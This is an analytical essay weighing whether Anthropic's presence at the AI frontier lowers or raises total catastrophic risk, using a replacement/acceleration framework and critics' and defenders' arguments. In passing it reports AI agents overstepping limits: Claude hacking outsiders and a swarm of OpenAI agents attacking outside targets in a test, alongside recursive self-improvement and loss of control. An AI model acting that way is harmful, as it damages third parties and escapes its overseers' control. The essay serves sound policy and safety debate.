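# Does a safety-focused AI lab lower or raise total risk? The replacement and acceleration tests

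## What the test asks

Some companies say they build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, to reduce AI risk. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the best known of these safety-motivated labs and the main example here. Its leaders warn that systems like their own could cause a catastrophe, but they still build them. The usual defence is that someone less careful would otherwise take their place.

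That defence works only if two conditions hold. The replacement condition is that the lab is safer than whoever would otherwise hold its position. The acceleration condition is that the lab's presence does not raise total risk by speeding up AI development. Total risk is the chance that any developer's system causes a catastrophe.

### The company and its warnings

All seven of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before starting the company in 2021, Vox reported in a 2023 profile. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, left after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and its approach to safety, according to Mint. OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly about Google some years earlier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Willison (2026) quotes that purpose from the 2021 certificate of incorporation: to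 "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the improvement of humanity.

When Vox visited, the company was valued at $4.1 billion, which was small for its industry. On 19 November 2026 it became the first frontier AI company to trade publicly, according to the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Reports of its value differ because they are based on prices at different times and on different share counts. The $2 trillion figure is based on the opening price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the value at the close was about $1.3 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted count, which adds the shares that options and similar claims would create.

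The replacement condition concerns what the lab will do later, when caution may require sacrifices, so it matters who controls the company. The founders set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, and under the 2023 plan its trustees would hold no equity and would eventually elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined the company's prospectus, which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. He found that the founders collectively vote a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

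In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," and he thought it deeply unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to wield it. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, made public that October, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News highlighted the phrase in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that the company wants investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI even though it admits that capability could outpace safety.

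A prospectus is fairly weak evidence of what anyone believes. Companies going public routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as another professor, Jay Ritter, told CBS News. But Anthropic's list fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Amodei had also voluntarily published his own warnings months earlier.

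People in this dispute use "catastrophe" to mean different things. Amodei has described two dangers that Anthropic had in mind by 2023: AI capable of producing biological weapons that could threaten millions, and AI whose autonomous misbehaviour could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, writes of human extinction or "full-scale disempowerment". Here, catastrophe means deaths in the millions, extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Lost jobs, fraud and ordinary cyberattacks don't count unless they lead to one of these. Because the definition covers different kinds of danger, a lab might guard very well against bioweapons but be no better than its rivals at keeping control of its own systems. How much safer it is then depends on which danger makes up most of the risk.

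### Passing one condition and failing the other

Suppose that, without a careful lab, a careless company would build a very powerful system in 2035 with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe. A careful lab builds the system instead. If the date stayed the same, the risk would be 15 percent, so the lab comfortably passes the replacement condition.

Now suppose the lab also makes the system arrive sooner. Investors see from its products what is possible, rivals copy its methods, everyone hurries, and the system arrives in 2033. Safety researchers and lawmakers lose 24 months. If each lost month adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, the total rises by six points to 21 percent. The world is then slightly worse off because the lab exists, even though the lab is safer than the company it displaced.

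A lab can also pass the acceleration condition and fail the replacement condition. For example, a careless lab might take a rival's place without changing anyone's timetable, but build a system that carries a 25 percent risk where the rival's carried 20 percent. So even a very good argument that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI doesn't show whether Anthropic meets the acceleration condition, and we can't judge how its safety compares with a rival's from evidence that it has sped up the race.

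The acceleration condition can be read strictly, as forbidding any added risk from speed, or leniently, as forbidding only enough added risk to cancel the good the lab does elsewhere. On the strict reading, the lab in the invented case would still fail if the hurry had added two points, even though the total risk would then be 17 percent, three points below where it started. The lenient reading fits the question of total risk better, and the later arithmetic uses it.

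The test combines arguments that many people have made. Vox's reporter asked in 2023 whether Anthropic was making AI safer than it would be otherwise, or only making it more powerful and speeding everyone toward catastrophe. Carlsmith weighed much the same considerations two years later, as he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic. He weighed the good things that frontier companies are well placed to do, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do, against its marginal role in worsening the race, shortening timelines and contributing to risky development and deployment. He concluded in Anthropic's favour, though "less sure than I'd like to be". He was about to draw a salary there, which is a reason to focus on his arguments more than his conclusion.

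### The world with the lab and the world without it

Both conditions depend on comparing total risk in the actual world with what it would have been if the lab had never existed. The difference is the lab's effect.

Much of the public argument is about whether Anthropic meets a standard of safety, not whether it is safer than the company that would have taken its place. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival lab xAI, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." That may well be true, but a lab could fall far short of the standard and still be safer than its replacement. Carlsmith, for one, thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction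 or disempowerment, and also that the world is better for having it.

People who praise a lab can also overlook the comparison. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading labs, as Huamani (2026) notes, and it recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". If it keeps that promise, it will have partly met an ideal of conduct. But whether total risk is lower also depends on how its rivals respond and what they would have done if it didn't exist.

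Another mistaken baseline is a world in which nobody builds the systems that Anthropic builds. Showing that Anthropic's researchers advanced AI capabilities does not by itself show that they brought dangerous systems any closer, since other people might have made the same advances in the same month. The defence "someone else would have done it" doesn't make the comparison either, unless the defender specifies who would have done it, when, and how carefully.

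Describing the world without the lab is difficult, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He reports that he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds in footnotes that one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead, and that the thought experiment might mislead because the company attracts safety-minded talent. If those people had stayed at OpenAI, it might be more careful than it is, or simply faster. If they had gone to universities and government institutes, they might have been helping to restrain the whole industry. Whether Anthropic looks good or bad could depend on which of these worlds it is compared with.

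The same difficulty arises with funding. In a LessWrong discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early investor in Anthropic argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so in most alternative worlds venture capital would have paid for the company from the start. A critic replied that the company would have had a harder time starting up without its safety-minded backers. They were disputing what would have happened if a funder had refused, which is a narrower question than what would have happened without Anthropic. If the investor is right, his money changed little, but that doesn't settle whether the company did harm. When asked in the same thread whether the safety work he had supported made up for the extra competition, he agreed that there was a question there and complained of "sign uncertainty", meaning not knowing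 whether one's effect is good or bad.

Whether seven people should have founded Anthropic in 2021 is also a different question from whether the company should shut down now, when it has about 5,300 employees and closing it would send staff, customers and computing contracts to its rivals. Carlsmith thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with what we know now. He says this does not oblige Anthropic to stop alone today, but that a time may come when it should. The test applies to the lab's effect, which Carlsmith separates from the effect of one person working there, since a person can do good even at a harmful company.

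### One line of accounting

The considerations on both sides fit into a single inequality. The lab lowers total risk if

**q × m + s > a × v + e**

The left side is the risk the lab removes, and the right side is the risk it adds. The quantity q is a probability, and a is a number of months. The other quantities are chances of catastrophe, measured in percentage points, or in percentage points per month for v. In the table, the "decisive system" is the AI system whose safety or failure determines the outcome for everyone.

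| Quantity | Meaning | What one would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| q | The chance that the lab's system stands where a rival's would have stood at the point that settles the outcome | How likely the lab is to build the decisive system, and whether a rival would have built it otherwise |
| m | The safety margin: how much lower the chance of catastrophe is when this lab, and not its replacement, builds a given system | Who the replacement would be, and how each company would behave under pressure with the same system in its hands |
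| s | The risk that the lab removes by influencing others | What rivals, researchers and governments do more safely because of the lab and would not have done anyway |
| a | The months by which the lab brings dangerous systems forward | When those systems would have arrived had the lab never existed |
| v | The value of a month: the added chance of catastrophe for each month lost | What people would have done with one more month to make the systems safer |
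| e | The risk that the lab's own systems add when they come on top of rivals' systems | How many dangerous systems exist only because the lab does, and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe |

Total risk with the lab equals total risk without it, minus q × m and s, plus a × v and e. The lab therefore lowers total risk exactly when the left side of the inequality is larger than the right. In the invented case above, the careful lab was certain to take the rival's place, so q was 1, and m was 5 points. With a at 24 months and v at a quarter of a point per month, the right side came to 6, so the lab raised total risk by one point.

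The replacement condition is that m is greater than zero. Meeting it adds little when q is small, because the gain is m multiplied by q. Even the most careful lab's own care does almost nothing if someone else builds the decisive system. The lab's case then has to rest on s. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, made part of such a case to Vox. He argued that a lack of experiments on frontier models, which in practice only a few rich companies can build, holds back safety research. If that research reaches other labs and they use it, the benefit counts toward s, whichever lab ends up ahead.

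Neither condition includes s or e, so the conditions and the inequality can give different answers. A lab might be safer than its replacement and speed nobody up, yet still raise total risk because most of its systems are extra. Another lab could be as careless as its replacement but lower total risk by persuading a government to act. When the answers differ, the inequality is the better guide because it tracks total risk, which is what people care about.

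If the lab is less careful than the company it displaced, m is negative. If it holds back a release and rivals slow down in response, or if it helps to win a law that slows everyone, a is negative because the lab has slowed development. A law that delays dangerous systems counts toward a, and one that makes rivals test their systems better counts toward s. If a law does both, its benefit should be divided between a and s so that it isn't counted twice.

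Simple addition is also an approximation, which works tolerably while each term is small. Large risks overlap, because a catastrophe that one system has already caused cannot happen again through another, so adding them overstates the total. Multiplying a by v treats every lost month as equally harmful, but losing a month just before a dangerous system arrives is unlikely to do the same harm as losing one ten years earlier.

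The inequality leaves out the benefits of AI, so someone who expects enormous gains in medicine and wealth could accept that a lab raises total risk and still approve of it. Carlsmith does not believe the direct benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger for any developer, including Anthropic. He thinks the only viable justification for building it is that someone else would do so anyway. For anyone who agrees with him, a safety-motivated lab that fails the comparison with its rivals has no other justification.

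## The case that a careful lab at the frontier lowers risk

People who defend safety-motivated labs usually argue that powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, so some company will be at the frontier, and it is better to have a careful one there than a careless one. They add that being at the frontier lets the careful company study the most capable models, set standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and be heard when governments write laws.

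Each step relies on facts about the world, and each bears on a different part of the inequality.

Even if AI is coming anyway, one more rich company working on it can make it arrive sooner. The number of months by which the lab brings dangerous systems forward is a. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he may be right. But if Anthropic moved the arrival of powerful AI from 2036 to 2035, a would still be 12.

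Someone will always be at the frontier, almost by definition, because some system is always the most capable. The defence depends on a stronger claim, that a rival would have filled Anthropic's place. If so, q can be large and e small. If there would instead have been one fewer company at the frontier, Anthropic's systems are extra and e grows.

A careful company is better than a careless one, other things being equal. The factual question is whether this company is more careful than its replacement would have been, and m is the size of that difference.

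Influence provides s only if others behave more safely because of the lab and the lab needs its place at the frontier to have that effect. If a research institute could have persuaded the same people, the same effect was possible without building anything dangerous.

The defence therefore mixes two arguments. One is that the lab's own system will take the place of a worse one that would otherwise have existed, which is q × m. The other is that the lab's presence makes everyone else's systems safer. Anthropic has used both, and its emphasis has shifted between them.

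### How Anthropic has put the case since 2023

Anthropic's early case for working at the frontier was about research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that buying access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it have to develop it themselves. These arguments all belong to s. Anthropic didn't argue there that a less careful company would otherwise take its place.

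Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research for that reason. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he had decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first Claude, partly to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said. "But it's not totally clear-cut." Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. In 2023, then, the argument required Anthropic to be close enough to the frontier to study it, but not to lead.

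In his notes on *Core Views*, the researcher Andy Matuschak found this case unpersuasive. He complained that Anthropic had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or whether those labs would pay attention to its safety work. He also saw enormous incentives to accelerate and no explanation of how the company would resist them. The complaint about other labs is serious because published research adds to s only if other developers use it.

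By 2024 Amodei's answer was what he called a "race to the top". He told TIME that Anthropic's way of competing could pressure rivals to match its safety commitments and might eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then released similar policies, though the similarity alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced them.

In December 2025, a forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted a passage that explicitly compares a safety-focused lab with a worse replacement. The commenter didn't name the source, but Anthropic evidently wrote it, since it refers readers to "our core views". The passage describes a calculated bet that, if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, it is better for labs that put safety first to be among the leaders than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". This is the q × m argument. The reference to "our core views"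 is a little misleading, because that 2023 document bases its case on access to frontier models and doesn't make this comparison.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called it arguably the most important development in a month full of news about the company. Anthropic wrote that slowing this process would be good, but that if slowing "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". The columnist Parmy Olson quoted the line in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* and asked why an explosion in AI capability would make everyone safer just because it began at Anthropic.

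The earlier arguments compare the actual world with one in which Anthropic leaves the frontier to others, or was never there. The June argument compares it with one in which Anthropic is present but slows down, so a critic could accept that argument in full and still think the founders should have stayed at OpenAI. The June argument also depends on facts that change from month to month, such as how far behind the least cautious developers are. A nine-month lead would leave room for a three-month pause. But a lead only reduces risk if the leader eventually uses it to be cautious, so the answer to Olson's question depends on m.

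In September, Amodei (2026) also changed the replacement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Someone who expects an authoritarian government to use powerful AI for repression or conquest will set m very high. But if Anthropic alone had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have been building frontier models, and one of them is a much more likely replacement than the Chinese state. The authoritarian replacement applies to a different decision, in which every company in the democracies stops. If we use it to defend Anthropic's existence, we have to multiply the large m by a very small q.

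In the same essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make models safer. This implies a large v, at least today, so on Amodei's own view any recent acceleration by Anthropic is more harmful.

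In its prospectus, which followed in October, Anthropic is more guarded about influence. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach couldn't fully mitigate. That means s might turn out to be small, though the warning doesn't show that the strategy has failed. Anthropic also gives a different reason for staying in front. On Mowshowitz's reading, it claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. So the company has a commercial motive for the same conduct that its essays defend on grounds of safety. The safety argument may still be right, but the conduct is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders act on it.

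Amodei made the clearest statement of the claim in November, when he wrote that a company run on Anthropic's principles could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world where the company didn't exist. He wrote that the race to the top aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market-like forces to spread them, and he denied that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". This aim makes the case depend more on s again, and less on q × m.

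Amodei gave an example of how these forces work. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of why his rivals acted, and he has a stake in the matter. "More interested" could also mean anything from a real change in how they train models to a new statement on their website.

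Amodei also acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that a leading company pulls the others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall. To show that, he would need to compare the pull with the acceleration, and stories about recruitment are evidence only about the pull.

### Why Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm

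Carlsmith's assessment of November 2025 is useful because it gives reasons and doubts that Anthropic's own documents tend to leave out. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to set good norms for the industry, publish safety research on frontier models, show people alarming behaviour in AI systems, and push for the right regulations and pauses. He also hopes that the company would, at the right time, switch to having its AI systems do a great deal of safety research.

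Nearly everything on the list belongs to s, and successful advocacy for a pause would lower a. Hardly anything on the list requires Anthropic to build the decisive system, so Carlsmith's verdict could hold even if q is small. That makes it more robust than the argument about ceding ground.

Carlsmith acknowledges the weak point in his case. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does these things at significant cost to its commercial success, and especially at crippling cost. Publishing research and writing good policies are fairly cheap, but moving most of the company's computing power to safety research in the middle of a race could be ruinously expensive, as could telling the world that its own products are too dangerous to build. Carlsmith's case is fairly secure if the cheap items make up most of s, but if the expensive ones do, it relies on behaviour he hesitates to count on.

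Carlsmith also considers an argument that a careful lab should quit. On this argument, the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing but all would do better if nobody raced. Perhaps Anthropic should therefore follow the policy it would want every developer to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers' stated beliefs and intentions suggest they would keep racing whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on Anthropic's or mirror its reasoning, so Anthropic's stopping would not lead them to stop.

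Whether Anthropic does more good than harm was not decisive for his choice of job. He accepts that an employee roughly strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But a particular job can be an exception. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes many of them are doing good there. Whether it's permissible to work at a harmful company, even when the results are good, is to him a further question, and his intuition is that it is permissible for at least some of these people.

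This separation limits what we can infer from a company's staff. Excellent safety researchers might join Anthropic because it lowers total risk, or because it raises total risk and they hope to reduce the damage. Their presence is some evidence about how the company will behave, but we can't determine the company's overall effect on risk from it.

### Calvin's objections and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, challenged Anthropic over a draft bill it had shared with Congress. His underlying question was what kind of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz reprinted Calvin's list of nine complaints and Amodei's long reply.

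Four of them concern speed and scale. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and reports that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Two concern its safety rules. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and it added a separate compliance framework that, according to Calvin, has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

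The remaining three concern how Anthropic deals with the public and with government. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter. The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, set an enormously high bar for federal officials who wanted to block a dangerous system. Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House reached a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies.

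Amodei answered with a list of things that Anthropic had done in the past year at commercial cost:

- It supported SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It set its safeguards against biological weapons so strictly that they block some legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their own more permissive models to those customers.
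- It had models of its Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this probably cost a significant part of a lead of several months.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries.

He wrote that such sacrifices "far outweigh" the complaints. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei regards the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude in research as ordinary business that predates his call for slower progress. He defends the changed safety rules as necessary flexibility and concedes that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark about second place and the draft bill better.

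Amodei's list is decent evidence about m. A company that gives up revenue and part of its lead for safety is more likely to do so again when it has a dangerous system. The evidence is strongest for biological weapons, where the cost is ongoing and rivals have chosen differently. It's weaker for loss of control over AI systems, which fewer of the items address. Mowshowitz, who thinks none of the decisions was a nefarious scheme, adds that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. A sacrifice that a company had little choice about is weaker evidence of its character.

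But the complaints about chips, computing power and automated research concern a, and a list of sacrifices doesn't answer them. A frontier company's ordinary business may be what speeds up the field. The deals came before the call to slow down, which helps to clear Amodei of hypocrisy but doesn't change their effect on when dangerous systems arrive.

The remark about second place has a similar problem. Amodei's reply contains a milder version, that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. In November, Amodei added in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If that's right, the remark was an exaggeration. A company that can do safety from second place can hold back whenever it is ahead and lose only part of its influence, while one that can't has to treat every delay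 as a threat to its mission. The Mythos decision fits the milder view, since Anthropic gave up part of its lead and apparently didn't think this defeated its purpose.

### What would change their minds

Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning "some of the most unfalsifiable circular logic to ever come out of Silicon Valley". She argues that if moving more cautiously is always more dangerous, nothing could make the company stop.

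Defenders of this case have named some evidence that would count against it. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable, and wrote that a key sign of it would be the failure of its safety techniques. Anthropic said it would then gather the evidence, sound the alarm and push for a worldwide effort to prevent dangerous AI from being developed. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so the sign could come too late. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

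Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, gave a more specific answer to the interviewer Rob Wiblin. He said he would not want to keep helping to build a system that could cause unlimited harm if there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Announcing that Anthropic was stopping might create the political will for serious regulation or lead other companies to stop too, but people might also laugh and keep racing.

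Anthropic has also changed its behaviour in response to evidence, at least modestly. Amodei came to favour slower progress after AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during a test. Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. These steps fall far short of stopping, but they count against Olson's earlier complaint that the company "is simply not slowing down".

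A narrower form of her objection still holds. The stopping conditions above are about whether AI, or a particular system, is too dangerous to build. Evidence of that danger doesn't clearly count against the separate claim that Anthropic lowers total risk. If powerful AI turns out to be more dangerous than Anthropic thought, that is a reason to stop building it, but it is also a reason to want a careful company in front if somebody is going to build it anyway. A company that wants to continue can always cite the second reason.

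The case that Anthropic's presence helps would be much weaker if rivals ignored its published safety methods, if it relaxed its safeguards as readily as they did when money was at stake, or if its releases regularly caused them to hurry. Checking Amodei's story about recruitment would require knowing which practice the candidates praised, when they praised it, and whether the rival was already planning to adopt it.

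## The case that a safety-focused lab raises risk

Some critics also judge Anthropic by total risk and conclude that the company has raised it. They argue that its founders added a strong competitor to a small field, that competition leaves less time for safety work, and that the company's good reputation makes the race look acceptable and makes it harder to regulate. The extra competitor adds to a and e. The reputation makes s negative if it leads other people to take more risk, and it adds to a if it helps defeat a law that would have slowed everyone.

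These critics can grant that Anthropic is safer than its replacement. The lab's extra care reduces risk only in proportion to q, but acceleration raises risk whichever company builds the decisive system. Suppose the lab is five points safer than its replacement and q is one in four, so its care removes 1.25 points of risk. If each lost month adds a quarter of a point, as in the earlier invented case, five months of acceleration cancel that benefit. A critic who thinks the lab has little good influence on others therefore needs to show only a modest acceleration.

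### The founders' work at OpenAI

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme, wrote a history of Anthropic in 2025. He blames its founders for rapidly scaling up the GPT language models at OpenAI, training ever larger models with more data and computing power, and then for starting a company that competed on capabilities. Ellen thinks each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the founders did later could compensate.

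Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book Ellen relies on, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a training run on a few dozen chips was still considered large. Some colleagues preferred to move more gradually. A majority of Anthropic's future founders also co-wrote a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale, and Ellen complains that competitors learned what to do next from such papers.

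Ellen doubts that someone else would have scaled these models soon anyway. Google invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on. Yet even after GPT-3 came out, he writes, Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade its executives to invest much more in language models. They hurried only after ChatGPT came out. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles.

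That guess is an estimate of a, but for OpenAI rather than Anthropic. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so it would also exist in a world without Anthropic. The years by which it may have sped up AI matter when comparing the actual world with one in which these seven people had chosen other careers. Their record at OpenAI is still useful evidence about m because it shows how they behave when speed and caution conflict. Ellen gives the direction of Anthropic's own effect on the pace, but not its size. He concedes that its early releases were no major advance on the state of the art.

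A few years' difference in when ChatGPT arrived might also make a much smaller difference to when dangerous systems arrive. If the supply of chips limits progress, a field that starts late can catch up quickly by using chips that have improved in the meantime. Some researchers at OpenAI defended early scaling partly on these grounds, saying that gradual progress now would prevent a sudden jump later. Ellen replies that a reckless company could offer the same excuse, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later sought huge investments in chip production. The second point is a good one because, if the boom paid for more chips, late starters would have had fewer of them to catch up with.

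The founders helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but Ellen thinks any company that reached the market first would have done similar safety work because customers and regulators would have demanded it. He therefore treats the founders' safety work as replaceable, but not their scaling. The two claims are compatible, since making a chatbot behave well is cheaper and more obviously profitable than committing a supercomputer to an unproven idea. But each claim needs its own evidence, and his main evidence that the safety work was replaceable is that Microsoft restrained its chatbot after a rushed release went badly.

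His verdict also depends on his belief that nobody can make artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, safe enough in time, and perhaps ever. On that view, almost all safety research is worthless, so s and m are both close to zero, and an extra month is valuable only if people use it to stop the technology. Someone who thinks the research can succeed should put higher numbers on s, m and the value of an extra month, and could accept most of Ellen's account of the history without accepting his conclusion.

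An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to the history, saying that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao was an unreliable source on the company. The employee gave little detail but strongly disagreed with Ellen, and said that if they had agreed, they would have quit and spoken out years ago.

### Broken promises and the safety margin

Mikhail Samin, another critic from the AI safety community, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone "fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". He is making a claim about a when he says "sooner" and about the whole inequality when he says "a higher probability", but he put no number on either. In his longer post on Anthropic's governance, he mostly gives reasons to think m is smaller than the company's reputation suggests.

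He reports that two early backers, Dustin Moskovitz and the FTX executive Nishad Singh, came away believing Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push it. Some employees have said that holding back was a strategic priority at the time but never a commitment.

Samin's evidence is better where he compares published documents. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Samin found that later versions left out this promise and that the list of changes didn't mention the omission. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model to require a stricter level of security, the company relaxed that level's requirements for preventing theft by its own staff.

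These changes show that a promise from Anthropic is a poor guide to what it will do once keeping it requires sacrifice. They are weaker evidence about m, because m is a difference between two companies. Samin himself writes that the other AI companies behaved much worse over SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024. He attributes Anthropic's better behaviour to its need to look good to its own employees. If he's right, Anthropic's safety margin depends on its employees being able to see what its leaders are doing and being willing to object. This is a fragile safeguard, but a company whose employees didn't care about safety would lack it.

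The employees' silence is also hard to interpret. Until 2024, some people who left Anthropic had signed agreements not to criticise it or reveal the agreement. Anthropic dropped the practice after an outsider exposed it, and said it wouldn't enforce the old agreements.

One commenter answered Samin's claim about "sooner" by comparing budgets. By the commenter's rough figures, the world spent $200 billion on AI capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety, so a company that added similar effort to both would speed up safety far more in proportion. Anthropic surely doesn't divide its effort evenly, given its $500 billion of computing deals. But in those figures the industry spends $1 on safety for every $2,000 on capabilities, so a company that spent even $1 in $100 on safety would raise the industry's ratio.

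Another commenter replied that extra money and researchers do little to speed up progress when each insight depends on an earlier one. On this view, time is the scarce resource, so v is high, s is low, and a well-funded safety team doesn't make up for a faster race. The disagreement is about how safety research works, and Anthropic's conduct hardly bears on it.

### What a good reputation makes possible

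Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his complaint that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." Shapira calls this "tractability washing", which means making a problem look solvable when it may not be. He thinks that if people openly in favour of speed had scaled GPT, the safety community would at least have understood its position.

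On this argument, the care usually cited in Anthropic's defence could raise total risk. A careless company in its place might have frightened the public, driven away talented recruits and provoked a strict law. A careful company could prevent all of that because people trust it. So even if Anthropic is safer than its replacement would have been, with m well above zero, the world might have been safer with the replacement.

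It is hard to identify people who would have resisted the race if Anthropic hadn't existed, but the Center for AI Safety thinks many of them work in AI safety. In its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, it wrote that safety organisations have criticised the company relatively little because of close personal ties, fear for future funding, and a widespread assumption that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so the financial reason for silence may grow. The newsletter's claim that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of the field is surely an exaggeration, since Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company, also funds such work. And if critics stay quiet because they have honestly concluded that Anthropic is the best of the companies, their silence is not evidence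 of harm.

SB 1047 would have let California act against a developer's unsafe practices before a catastrophe. Anthropic lobbied for a version in which the state could sue only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. Samin reports that its opposition made some organisations that would normally have backed the bill less willing to spend money on it. Critics worry about this kind of influence because opposition from Meta would not have swayed anyone in AI safety. By Samin's count, Anthropic got five of nine requested changes in full and three in part, yet it never formally endorsed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. But Ellen notes that the bill's supporters welcomed Amodei's late and mildly favourable letter as one of the best developments of the campaign. Whether the bill would have done better without Anthropic is unclear.

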